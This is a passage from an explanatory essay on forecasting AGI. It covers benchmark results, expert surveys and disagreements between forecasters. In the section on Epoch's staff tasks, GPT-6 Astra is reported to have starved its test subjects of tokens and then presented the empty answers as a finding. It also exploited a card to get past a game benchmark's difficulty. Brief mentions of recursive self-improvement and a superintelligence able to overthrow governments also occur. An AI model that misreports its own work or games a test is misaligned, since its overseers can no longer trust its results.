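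If longer tasks come to include whole research projects, each doubling on Ruth's chart also raises the chance that an AI system finds the method Daniel is waiting for. He could still forecast 2045, but he could no longer treat another doubling as almost irrelevant to that date, as he had before.

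## What do tests of AI systems show?

Ruth and Daniel can already check some of their expectations against test results. If the scaling view is right, weaknesses should shrink as developers use more compute, and models should start solving problems unlike those in their training data. If the structural view is right, scores should rise wherever a computer can mark the answers, but models should barely improve at a few things, such as learning on the job or deciding which questions matter. The most useful tests are those on which models recently scored close to zero, because scores should have stayed there if models lacked a necessary capability.

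### Mathematics that nobody had solved

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be distributed. For example, a standard formula estimates that there are about 78,628 primes below one million, which is 130 more than the actual 78,498. The hypothesis implies that this error is at most about 550, and it gives a similarly tight limit for every larger number.

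Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The resulting proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Reading it at a line a second for eight hours a day would take 590 days. Lean's community certified the proof the next day. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that outside computer checks also confirmed a 76,000-line version, which was posted five days after the first and would take under three days to read at the same pace.

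AI systems have also succeeded on FrontierMath, a set of original problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. A computer can check the answers. When FrontierMath appeared in November 2024, leading models solved fewer than 2% of the problems. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, had predicted 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts, but models reached 94% by September. On Tier 4, the hardest group of problems, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98%.

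A fixed set of problems such as FrontierMath is useful because failed attempts lower the score, while a list of famous proofs leaves them out. *Math used to be strangely hard for LLMs* calls one of GPT-6 Astra's results fantastic for $2,000 but adds that the real price includes failed attempts and part of the cost of developing the model.

These results strongly support the scaling view, but they are less relevant to what Daniel is waiting for. Alpöge guided the approach, and Lean could reject a bad step without human judgement. The project did not require Claude to become a better mathematician over six months.

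### Easy questions, sixteen times over

A model that helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis can still miscount coffee mugs. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of several mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants.

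Each model had six tries at every question, without tools. The strictest measure is the chance that a model gets four tries right on all four questions in a family, which makes sixteen correct answers. For one question with c correct tries out of six, the chance that four tries drawn at random are all correct is:

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

Here C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n. Six correct tries give 15/15, or 100%. Five give 5/15, so one wrong try cuts the score for that question to a third. Kelly and colleagues then multiply the scores for the four questions.

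| Model | Right on a single try | Right all sixteen times | All sixteen, vision questions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 73.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 90.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% | 30.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 62.4% |

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try but averaged 86% on the sixteen-answer measure. Much of that drop follows from arithmetic, because a model that is right 99% of the time, with independent errors, gets sixteen in a row right 85% of the time.

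The exam can't show that people are more reliable than the best models. Four people tried each original question, and they were right 90.8% of the time on the questions kept for the final exam, even after Kelly and colleagues had removed every question that fewer than three of the four solved. At that rate, sixteen independent answers would all be right only 21% of the time. The true figure could be much higher, because nobody tested people repeatedly. The exam also overstates how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because it includes only questions that at least one earlier model got wrong.

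People did worst on the test's mathematical and procedural questions and best on its vision questions, while models did the reverse. Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the models' wrong answers, mostly through misjudged positions and miscounted objects. Extra reasoning helped much less with these errors. Switching Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low reasoning effort lowered its score by 42 points on mathematical questions and only 3 on vision.

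The pattern of failures within families suggests a less fundamental problem than the missing picture of the physical world that LeCun complains about. A model that couldn't count overlapping objects at all should fail most questions in a family that requires it, but failing one question only weakly predicted failing the others in its family. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5% on the sixteen-answer measure, and would have scored 77.4% if its failures had fallen on questions independently. Some individual pictures are hard for models. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant but had little trouble with the other three questions.

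The vision scores also rose by 16 points between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and by 32 between the two Claude models. This weakness is shrinking quickly from one version to the next, as Ruth expects.

### Work that somebody would pay for

Epoch AI has also tested whether models could do its own staff's jobs, including designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. Graders apply the standard they would use for an employee, and a score of 100% means Epoch could reasonably hand over the task. Epoch tested six models on 11 tasks in October 2026, and the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

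In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn that a score of 65% doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job, since the models may have met the easier requirements and missed the hard ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying such a small token budget that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do.

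None of the newer models that took the test in November met the employee standard on any task. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) gives Claude Fable 5.2 an average of 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. However, two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so they may be unreliable at checking their own work.

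Models have passed none of the tasks partly because of how Epoch chooses them. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If researchers remove tasks that models can do, the models will keep failing the ones that remain.

A larger sample of paid work shows quick progress from a low base. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* covers freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human judges compare each result with a professional's version and count it as a success only if it is at least as good. The best agent's success rate rose from 2.5% when the benchmark came out to 15.8% with Claude Fable 5, although the newer agents also had better supporting software. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic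 value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that projects like these are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score wouldn't mean that AI could do all the work of a digital profession.

Some of the best evidence for the structural view comes from research on AI. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether agents could invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. In the published technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of the published technique's performance gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

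Models may look so strong in mathematics and so unoriginal in these experiments because mathematical ideas take less time and computing power to test. Lean can reject a faulty step quickly, so a model can try a huge number of bad ideas. A training experiment takes far more time and computing power, so an agent needs good ideas early. Automatic checking is a less likely explanation, because a computer could score these experiments too. One technique is little evidence for a general conclusion, but this explanation weakens the hope that a million automated researchers would soon find a method for continual learning.

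### How long a task can be

Ruth's forecast depends on the length of the tasks that agents can finish. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the usual measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Skilled people complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take. Agents then try the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that relates their success to the human time:

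P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

- P is the chance that the agent succeeds.
- t is the time the task takes a skilled person.
- h is the *50% time horizon*, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time.
- b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

An agent's horizon is measured by how long tasks take a person, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon might finish an eight-hour task in twenty minutes. With b at 0.86, this agent would succeed at 80% of the tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, 50% of those that take eight hours and 20% of those that take 40 hours.

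The 2025 paper put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at about 50 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, about the same rate Ruth uses. In February 2026 METR estimated a horizon of 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a wide margin of error, from 6 to 98 hours, because it had few tasks that were too long for the model to complete.

Even the bottom of that February range implies growth faster than one doubling every seven months, and METR has since estimated that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. If the seven-month figure is too slow, Ruth's date of early 2031 is too late. But her forecast assumes a 50% success rate, and an employer would want a half-year project to succeed more often than that. The 2025 paper found that the horizon at 80% success was about a fifth of the horizon at 50%. Requiring 80%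 success adds 2.3 doublings, or 16 months at her original rate, which would move her forecast to the spring of 2032.

The trend supports the scaling view for tasks with clear instructions and automatic marking, but it provides much less evidence about the accounts department in Ruth and Daniel's bet. Benchmarks also become less useful over time. Sarma and colleagues note that scores on leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years, and that researchers have found questions from widely used benchmarks in training data.

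### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of the puzzles that grew out of Chollet's paper, consists of small turn-based games with no instructions. A player has to work out the controls, the goal and how to reach it. People can solve all the games, but in May 2026 GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. These scores are a strong example of a missing capability. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes models that detected what a move had changed but failed to turn it into a general rule, or mistook the game for a familiar one.

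GPT-6 Astra then scored up to 99.9%. The score depended heavily on the *harness*, the software that passes information between the game and the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long conversations.

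| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public to see how many moves people need. At maximum effort in OpenAI's harness, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, counting only people who completed the level. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep separating people from AI.

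By Chollet's definition of intelligence, this result matters more than the Riemann proof, because the games measure how little experience a system needs. It is a clear win for Ruth on learning from a few examples, unless everything Astra read in training counts as experience. ARC Prize still doesn't call Astra an AGI, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals. Participants also got through about nine games in a 90-minute session, or one every ten minutes, which is very different from spending six months in a job.

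Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* tests learning over a longer period. Earthborne Rangers is an obscure card game about exploring a wilderness, so models are unlikely to have memorised it. An experienced person takes two to four hours to play through the part that Epoch uses. A model plays it ten times and can keep notes, which for a person would be roughly a week of full-time practice. Its score is the number of objectives it completes, out of 21, in the better of its last two playthroughs.

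To measure learning, Epoch compares this result with a run of only two playthroughs. In July 2026 the extra practice made no clear difference or even lowered the score. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained 5 objectives from it in one setting, and other leading models gained 2 or 3. Thirteen people completed the same test, and the best models now beat the median among them on average. (Astra's scores first shot up after it learned to exploit one card that bypasses much of the game's difficulty. Epoch then banned the card, although the best human player had used it too.)

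The weights stayed fixed throughout, so all this learning came from notes and the compressed record of earlier play. The gain from practice rose from zero to 5 objectives within a few months, which is evidence for Ruth's side of the bet. Epoch also tried runs of 18 playthroughs but gave them up in September because the extra practice had little effect for its cost, while people may need dozens of playthroughs to master the game. Daniel can point to this result, since an employee has to keep improving after the first week.

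Poor notes may explain the plateau. Generality Labs, which audited the benchmark in July, found that agents left contradictions in their notes and filled them with irrelevant anecdotes. It recommended making the agents reorganise their notes regularly, but Epoch AI refused because it considers keeping good notes part of the test. That seems right for measuring what models do by themselves, but it leaves unknown how well these models would learn with a better system for organising their notes. Newer models may also already plateau at a different point.

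### One ability or many?

A forecaster who extends a curve for mathematics to office work is assuming that the two improve together. Psychologists check this kind of assumption with factor analysis, which can show how much of the variation in people's test results a single combined score accounts for. The version here, principal component analysis, calls the best combined score the first component. If all the tests correlate equally with one another, the first component's share of the variation is:

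share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

Here k is the number of tests and r is the correlation between any two. Four tests with a correlation of 0.9 give a share of 92.5%, so one number summarizes each test-taker's four scores almost completely. A correlation of 0.3 gives 47.5%, which is within the 40% to 60% that psychologists usually find in people. With no correlation the share is 25%, and the combined score is no better a summary than the score on any one of the four tests.

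In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) treated AI models as test-takers. He collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Of these, 19 had results on all five main benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. A single component accounted for 90% of the variation in scores.

Some of that share comes from newer models being better at everything. After Krakauer subtracted the trend over time, the share fell to 77%. He also compared models released close together. The single component accounted for 92% of the variation among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among seven from the following six months. Krakauer thinks the early models improved together because every laboratory was using the same method, larger networks and more data, and that the laboratories then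 began to specialise in areas such as code and long reasoning.

Seven models is a tiny sample, and the fall may have another explanation. As models approach full marks on a test, the remaining differences between them are mostly noise, and noise on one test doesn't correlate with noise on another. The shared component would then shrink even if every model still had one underlying ability. Krakauer notes that a benchmark near its ceiling is useless for this analysis. No second component passed his statistical tests, so at most the general factor has weakened.

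Results from 2026, however, fit specialisation. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics on Epoch's index but 164 in software, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Their successors roughly tie on the overall index but differ more sharply on individual tests. GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 19 points on the sixteen-answer measure in Humanity's First Exam and lost to it by 17 points on Epoch's staff tasks.

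A strong general factor would make Ruth's method more reliable, because progress on one kind of task would predict progress on the others. But it wouldn't show that models will gain the abilities they lack. The factor is calculated from differences between models' scores, so if every model scores zero on storing long-term memories, that ability has no effect on it.

### Was it scale or a changed method?

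The jump on ARC-AGI-3 from less than 1% to 99.9% may not be due to scale alone, because a new model usually combines more compute with different training data, new training methods and better software. OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra to years of research and large investments in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Outsiders can't tell how much each factor contributed, or whether the research produced something that Daniel would call a new way of learning.

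The harness is easier to study because researchers can change it without changing the model. Before Astra, OpenAI's engineers investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly on ARC-AGI-3 and found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* attributes much of the model's confusion to settings like this one. Changing the settings raised the scores without further training, so some of what looked like a missing capability was a fault in the test software.

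Astra's results show that a design change can also replace compute. In the standard harness, raising the reasoning effort from low to maximum lifted its score from 17.5% to 62.7%. In OpenAI's harness, Astra scored 96.7% with no reasoning effort. The game mostly requires the model to remember, although the standard results alone would suggest that it requires a great deal of reasoning. Ruth would call the change of harness a software setting, and Daniel would call it memory. Neither description explains the rise to 62.7% in the standard harness, which must come largely from the model itself.

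Separating scale from method in training would take four models. The scores here are invented:

| | Original compute | Ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| **Old method** | 10% | 30% |
| **New method** | 40% | 90% |

A company that adds compute and adopts a new method at the same time sees its score rise from 10% to 90%. More compute alone would have added 20 points, and the new method alone would have added 30. The other 30 points appear only when the company combines the two, so they can't be credited to either one alone. If the company publishes only the two scores, Ruth and Daniel can each claim the whole improvement.

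Laboratories often run comparisons like this on small models. They have little reason to do it at full size, since it is expensive to train a large model and they already expect the method to be worse. Ruth and Daniel's bet avoids part of the problem by keeping the agent's weights fixed during its six months in the accounts department. But if a laboratory had invented a new way to train models to take notes, the agent could pass with its weights fixed, and Ruth and Daniel would still have to argue about why it passed.

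## How much does the predicted date depend on the definition?

Ruth's and Omar's definitions lead to AGI dates almost three years apart, but real forecasts can differ by far more. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the forecasts for two definitions that seem to describe nearly the same event were 69 years apart.

### The same event in 2047 and 2116

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. The survey included separate questions about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) and "full automation of labor".

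| | HLMI | Full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | "Unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" | For every occupation, "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers" |
| Instruction | "Think feasibility, not adoption" | The same |
| Assumption | No major disruption to science | None stated |
| Earlier questions on particular jobs | None | Dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and an example of a job machines would take over last |
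| Number of answers | 1,714 | 774 |
| 10% chance by | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance by | 2047 | 2116 |

An occupation is a collection of tasks, so a machine that beats people at every task should also beat them at every occupation, and full automation should come no later than HLMI. The survey told respondents to ignore adoption in both questions, although Sarma and colleagues describe full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which would explain a long delay after HLMI.

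Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap. Some respondents may have considered adoption anyway, or thought of physical work only when the question mentioned occupations. Others may have expected wars or similar disruptions to science, which only the HLMI question told them to ignore. Answering questions about surgeons and truck drivers may also have made automation seem harder.

Physical work is probably not the main reason. When respondents named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated, the most common category was computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by science (77). Construction was not in the top five. A more likely reason seems to be that thinking about a particular job reminds people of everything that makes it difficult, and AI researchers know their own job best.

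The gap found in 2023 also appeared in 2016, when 352 researchers answered the questions for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

A real change in the definition can affect forecasts much less than a change in wording, such as asking about occupations instead of tasks, which moved researchers' answers by decades. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that asked when machines would collectively beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. Respondents gave this a 50% chance by 2060, almost the same date that the 2016 respondents gave for the harder target of *every* task.

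The predicted date also depends on the format of the answer. Grace and colleagues gave all their respondents the same definition of HLMI, but asked half for the chance of HLMI by certain years and the other half for the years by which that chance would reach certain levels. The first group predicted a 50% chance of HLMI in 34 years, and the second group predicted it in 17. Nobody knows which format gives better forecasts.

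The predicted date also depends on how one combines the survey answers. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, which gave a 50% chance by 2047. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* uses the same survey but gives the task and occupation questions equal weight and reports the median expert, who gives automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The middle half of the experts gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048, so no single number represents them well.

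The dates predicted in 2023 are also getting old. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* summarises the answers to the 2024 round as "sooner than we thought".

### A quiz, a video game and a model Ferrari

Forecasters can avoid vague wording by listing exact tests. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, does this in two AGI questions, one weaker and one stronger. For each, a single system has to pass every test on that question's list.

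| | Weaker question | Stronger question |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass as human in a test of the type used for the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass as human for two hours with text, images and audio, against judges trying to expose it |
| Knowledge and reasoning | Score 90% on sentences with ambiguous pronouns, and match the 75th percentile of students in SAT mathematics | Score at least 75% in every subject on MMLU, and 90% on average |
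| Another skill | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* with under 100 hours of play | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Physical work | None | Assemble a detailed model Ferrari from its instructions |

Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts for targets like these fell from 50 years away to about five years from 2025, or around 2030, even when the target included robotics. A robot that can build a model car, as the stronger question requires, may still be unable to wire a house, and the question doesn't require it to be cheaper than a person.

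A drawback of exact tests is that a system can fail them for reasons unrelated to intelligence. The weaker question requires that the system had fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data, which is hard to guarantee for a model trained on much of the internet. The Loebner competition has also stopped running, so somebody would have to organise an equivalent test. GPT-6 Astra learns unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people, so it could presumably explore *Montezuma's Revenge*. Forecasts for the weaker question now depend partly on whether forecasters expect anyone to arrange the tests.

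### Capability, deployment and social change

Suppose an AI system can prepare any company's accounts by 2030, half of all companies use it by 2038, and employment in accounting falls sharply by 2042. Forecasters who agree on all of this might still date the automation of accounting to 2030, 2038 or 2042, depending on how they define it. Sarma and colleagues therefore treat capability, deployment and social change as separate stages.

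A target based only on capability can give a very early date. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers, covering over 6,000 text-based tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, leading models will succeed 88% to 97% of the time on most text-based tasks by 2030.

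The forecast by Mertens and colleagues and the 2116 forecast for full automation of labor predict different things, so the 86 years between them don't measure how much experts disagree. Mertens and colleagues chose tasks that language models could attempt and counted work as successful if it was minimally sufficient. Full automation of labor requires machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people.

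Deployment has moved more slowly. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) estimates that 5.7% of work tasks were done with AI assistance at the end of 2025. Social change has been slower still, and Todd finds no large effects on GDP or employment so far.

Some researchers expect these delays to last. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because companies, laws and habits take time to adapt. They think it is hard to find a middle ground between this view and Kokotajlo's scenario *AI 2027*. The two views differ partly because *AI 2027* is mostly about what AI will be able to do, while Narayanan and Kapoor focus mostly on how it spreads. But the two sides also disagree about whether very capable AI could speed up its own deployment,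 for example by redesigning a company around itself.

The three stages may not come in order. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nothing slows development. Such a system could cause enormous social change before ordinary companies had deployed it or anyone had built a robot that could do a plumber's job.

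### An average or a minimum

Definitions that use a profile of abilities need a way to combine the scores. For example, a hypothetical system has ten equally weighted faculties, nine at 95% of the human level and one at 10%, so its average is 86.5%. The weak faculty improves by 10 points a year and the others do not change.

- For an *average* of 90%, the weak faculty has to reach 45%, which takes 3.5 years.
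- For *every faculty* to reach 90%, the weak one has to rise by 80 points, which takes 8 years.

A forecaster could describe either target as "90% of human level", but one date is more than twice as far away as the other.

If the nine strong faculties improve to 100%, the average reaches 91% even if the weak one stays at 10%. A forecaster using the average would then announce AGI without any progress on the weakness. That might be reasonable if the weakness is poor hearing, since an office assistant can read transcripts, but not if it is memory.

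The steady gain of 10 points a year is also an assumption. If the weak faculty is continual learning and the structural view is right, its score might stay near 10% for years and then jump.

### Combining the scaling and structural views

Most forecasters are not certain of either view. They can combine the two with a formula:

P(t) = p × F(t) + (1 − p) × G(t)

- P(t) is the chance of AGI by date t.
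- p is the chance that scaling is enough.
- F(t) is the chance of AGI by that date if scaling is enough.
- G(t) is the chance of AGI by that date if it needs a new structural capability.

If F is 60% and G is 10% for a given date, and p is 50%, the total is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 35%. The last column of the table shows what happens if G is 40% instead, perhaps because AI systems help find the missing capability.

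| Chance that scaling is enough | AGI by that date, with G = 10% | AGI by that date, with G = 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 44% |
| 50% | 35% | 50% |
| 80% | 50% | 56% |

When G is 10%, someone who leans strongly towards scaling gives AGI two and a half times the chance that a sceptic does, but when G is 40%, their estimates are nearly the same. Disagreement about scaling therefore affects the predicted date less if automated researchers can invent what scaling can't provide.

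The definition affects the predicted date through all three inputs. Under Omar's definition, p is close to 100%, because a week of office work probably needs no new mechanism. If the definition includes learning a job over six months, p is lower. Adding nursing to that definition lowers p further and also reduces F and G.

People usually quote the date by which they give AGI a 50% chance of arriving, and that date can be very sensitive to p, the probability that scaling is enough. Suppose AGI is certain to arrive by 2035 if scaling is enough. If it isn't, suppose the chance that AGI has arrived is zero until 2035 and then rises by one percentage point a year. The 50% date is before 2035 if p is 55%, 2044 if p is 45%, and about 2052 if p is 40%. Lowering p by 15 percentage points therefore delays the forecast by roughly 17 years or more.

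Something similar probably widens the gap between the 50% dates in the 2023 survey. The two 10% dates, 2027 and 2037, are only ten years apart. But if a large minority of respondents expect full automation to take centuries, the average probability rises very slowly as it approaches 50%, so a modest difference in probability can move the date by decades. A forecast that gives probabilities for several dates, such as 2030, 2040 and 2060, is much harder to misread.

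The formula also shows how a forecaster should react when a date passes. Suppose that p is 50% and that the chance of AGI by 2030 is 40% if scaling is enough and 2% if it is not. If 2030 goes by without AGI, p should fall to:

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.98) = 38%

Simply adding two years to the old forecast would ignore this evidence.

### How many breakthroughs?

G depends on how many things are missing. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, thought that AI might need one new algorithm or four more breakthroughs. A simple model treats breakthroughs as random events that arrive at a constant average rate. The chance of getting at least k of them is:

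P = 1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2! + … + m^(k−1)/(k−1)!)

Here m is the average number of breakthroughs in the period. If breakthroughs happen once every five years on average, m is 2 for a ten-year period. The chance of at least two is then 1 − e^(−2) × (1 + 2), or 59%.

| Breakthroughs needed | Chance within ten years | Chance if they arrive twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 98% |
| 2 | 59% | 91% |
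| 3 | 32% | 76% |
| 4 | 14% | 57% |

Two people can thus agree that researchers make a breakthrough every five years and still disagree about the next decade. A forecaster who thinks AI needs only continual learning to do office work would use the first row. One whose definition also requires a robot nurse with a good world model might use the third.

One assumption lowers the model's estimate: breakthroughs arrive in a single stream, supplying one requirement after another, whereas laboratories work on many problems at once. If each of the four breakthroughs had its own research effort, with an average rate of one success every five years, each would have an 86% chance of arriving within ten years, and the chance of getting all four would be 56% instead of 14%. But some problems may be impossible to work on until others are solved, and a breakthrough may turn out to be useless for AGI. Nobody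 has a good estimate of the rate either, so the table is more useful for understanding why two people disagree than for choosing a date.

### Kokotajlo and Erdil

A discussion in November 2026 between Daniel Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, shows how differences in what is being forecast get mixed with disagreements about facts. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, writes that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. The 13-year gap may partly reflect the different targets, because superintelligence could exist in a data centre long before machines had taken over every job.

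Patel also gives Kokotajlo's and Erdil's estimates for the same target, an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50% and Erdil at around 20%. They agreed that this is not a huge difference.

A rough calculation can turn Erdil's 20% into a date. If the chance per year stays constant, 20% by the start of 2029 becomes 50% around the middle of 2033. This is about six years after Kokotajlo's date, so by this estimate nearly half of the 13 years comes from a disagreement about facts, and the rest comes from the choice of target. (Erdil did not give the 2033 date, and may not think that the yearly chance is constant.)

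Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether there will be a *software-only singularity*, and changing the definition of AGI wouldn't resolve that. In a software-only singularity, AI would improve itself recursively without much additional computing power or new outside data, which might compress ten years of progress into six months. Erdil thinks the evidence doesn't justify much confidence that this will happen. Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to become fully automated in 2027, and that progress will probably then accelerate a great deal.

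Both men have also changed their forecasts. The opening section of a 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast interview with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu is titled "AGI will take another 3 decades", which implies about 2055. Erdil has since moved to 2040 for full automation, which is if anything a harder target than AGI, so his view of the facts must have changed. *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027* gives Kokotajlo's earlier median for AGI as 2029.

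Whether an explosion has happened by the start of 2029 will be only modest evidence about who is right. Kokotajlo gave an explosion by then at least 2.5 times the probability that Erdil did, and Erdil gave no explosion at least 1.6 times the probability that Kokotajlo did. Erdil's predictions for 2027 are easier to check. He expects robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed and AI that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online store.

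Other forecasters have also disagreed when asked about the same outcome. In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers asked how likely it was that, within the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

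### How earlier forecasts turned out

It is too early to check a forecast of AGI for 2040, but the predicted dates for some smaller milestones have passed. In October 2026, Todd compared 18 months of these smaller forecasts with what happened.

| Target | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
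| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |
| Share of work tasks done with AI assistance | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
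| GDP and employment | Most forecasters: no large effects yet | No large effects yet |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve a problem like one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, until about 2054. Todd gave this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted the progress in mathematics, and Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

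Todd attributes part of his error to how benchmark scores grow. When a score is low, a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings. Someone who sees the first rise and expects the next step to be from 10% to 12% will forecast progress that is much too slow. Todd also didn't know in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number between the old trend and the new one, but progress continued at the faster rate.

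These results are a good reason to move capability forecasts earlier, but a much weaker reason to do the same for forecasts of social change, because most people were right about GDP and employment. A forecaster who had treated "AI will solve famous mathematical problems" and "AI will transform the economy" as the same target would have been badly wrong about one of them.

The scoring doesn't show that AGI is close under every definition. It covers only eighteen months, and general improvement in models raised several of the scores, so the misses are not independent. Todd's comparison also includes no test of whether AI can learn a job over six months, so a forecaster who underestimated progress on FrontierMath could still expect that ability too early.

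*AI 2027*, one of the most aggressive forecasts, has had mixed results. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, and Anthropic was earning around $65 billion by then. But overall, events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, counting from its publication in April 2025, an event the scenario places at the end of 2027 would happen between spring 2028 and early 2029. That delay is small compared with the gap between the dates survey respondents gave for two questions about the same machines.

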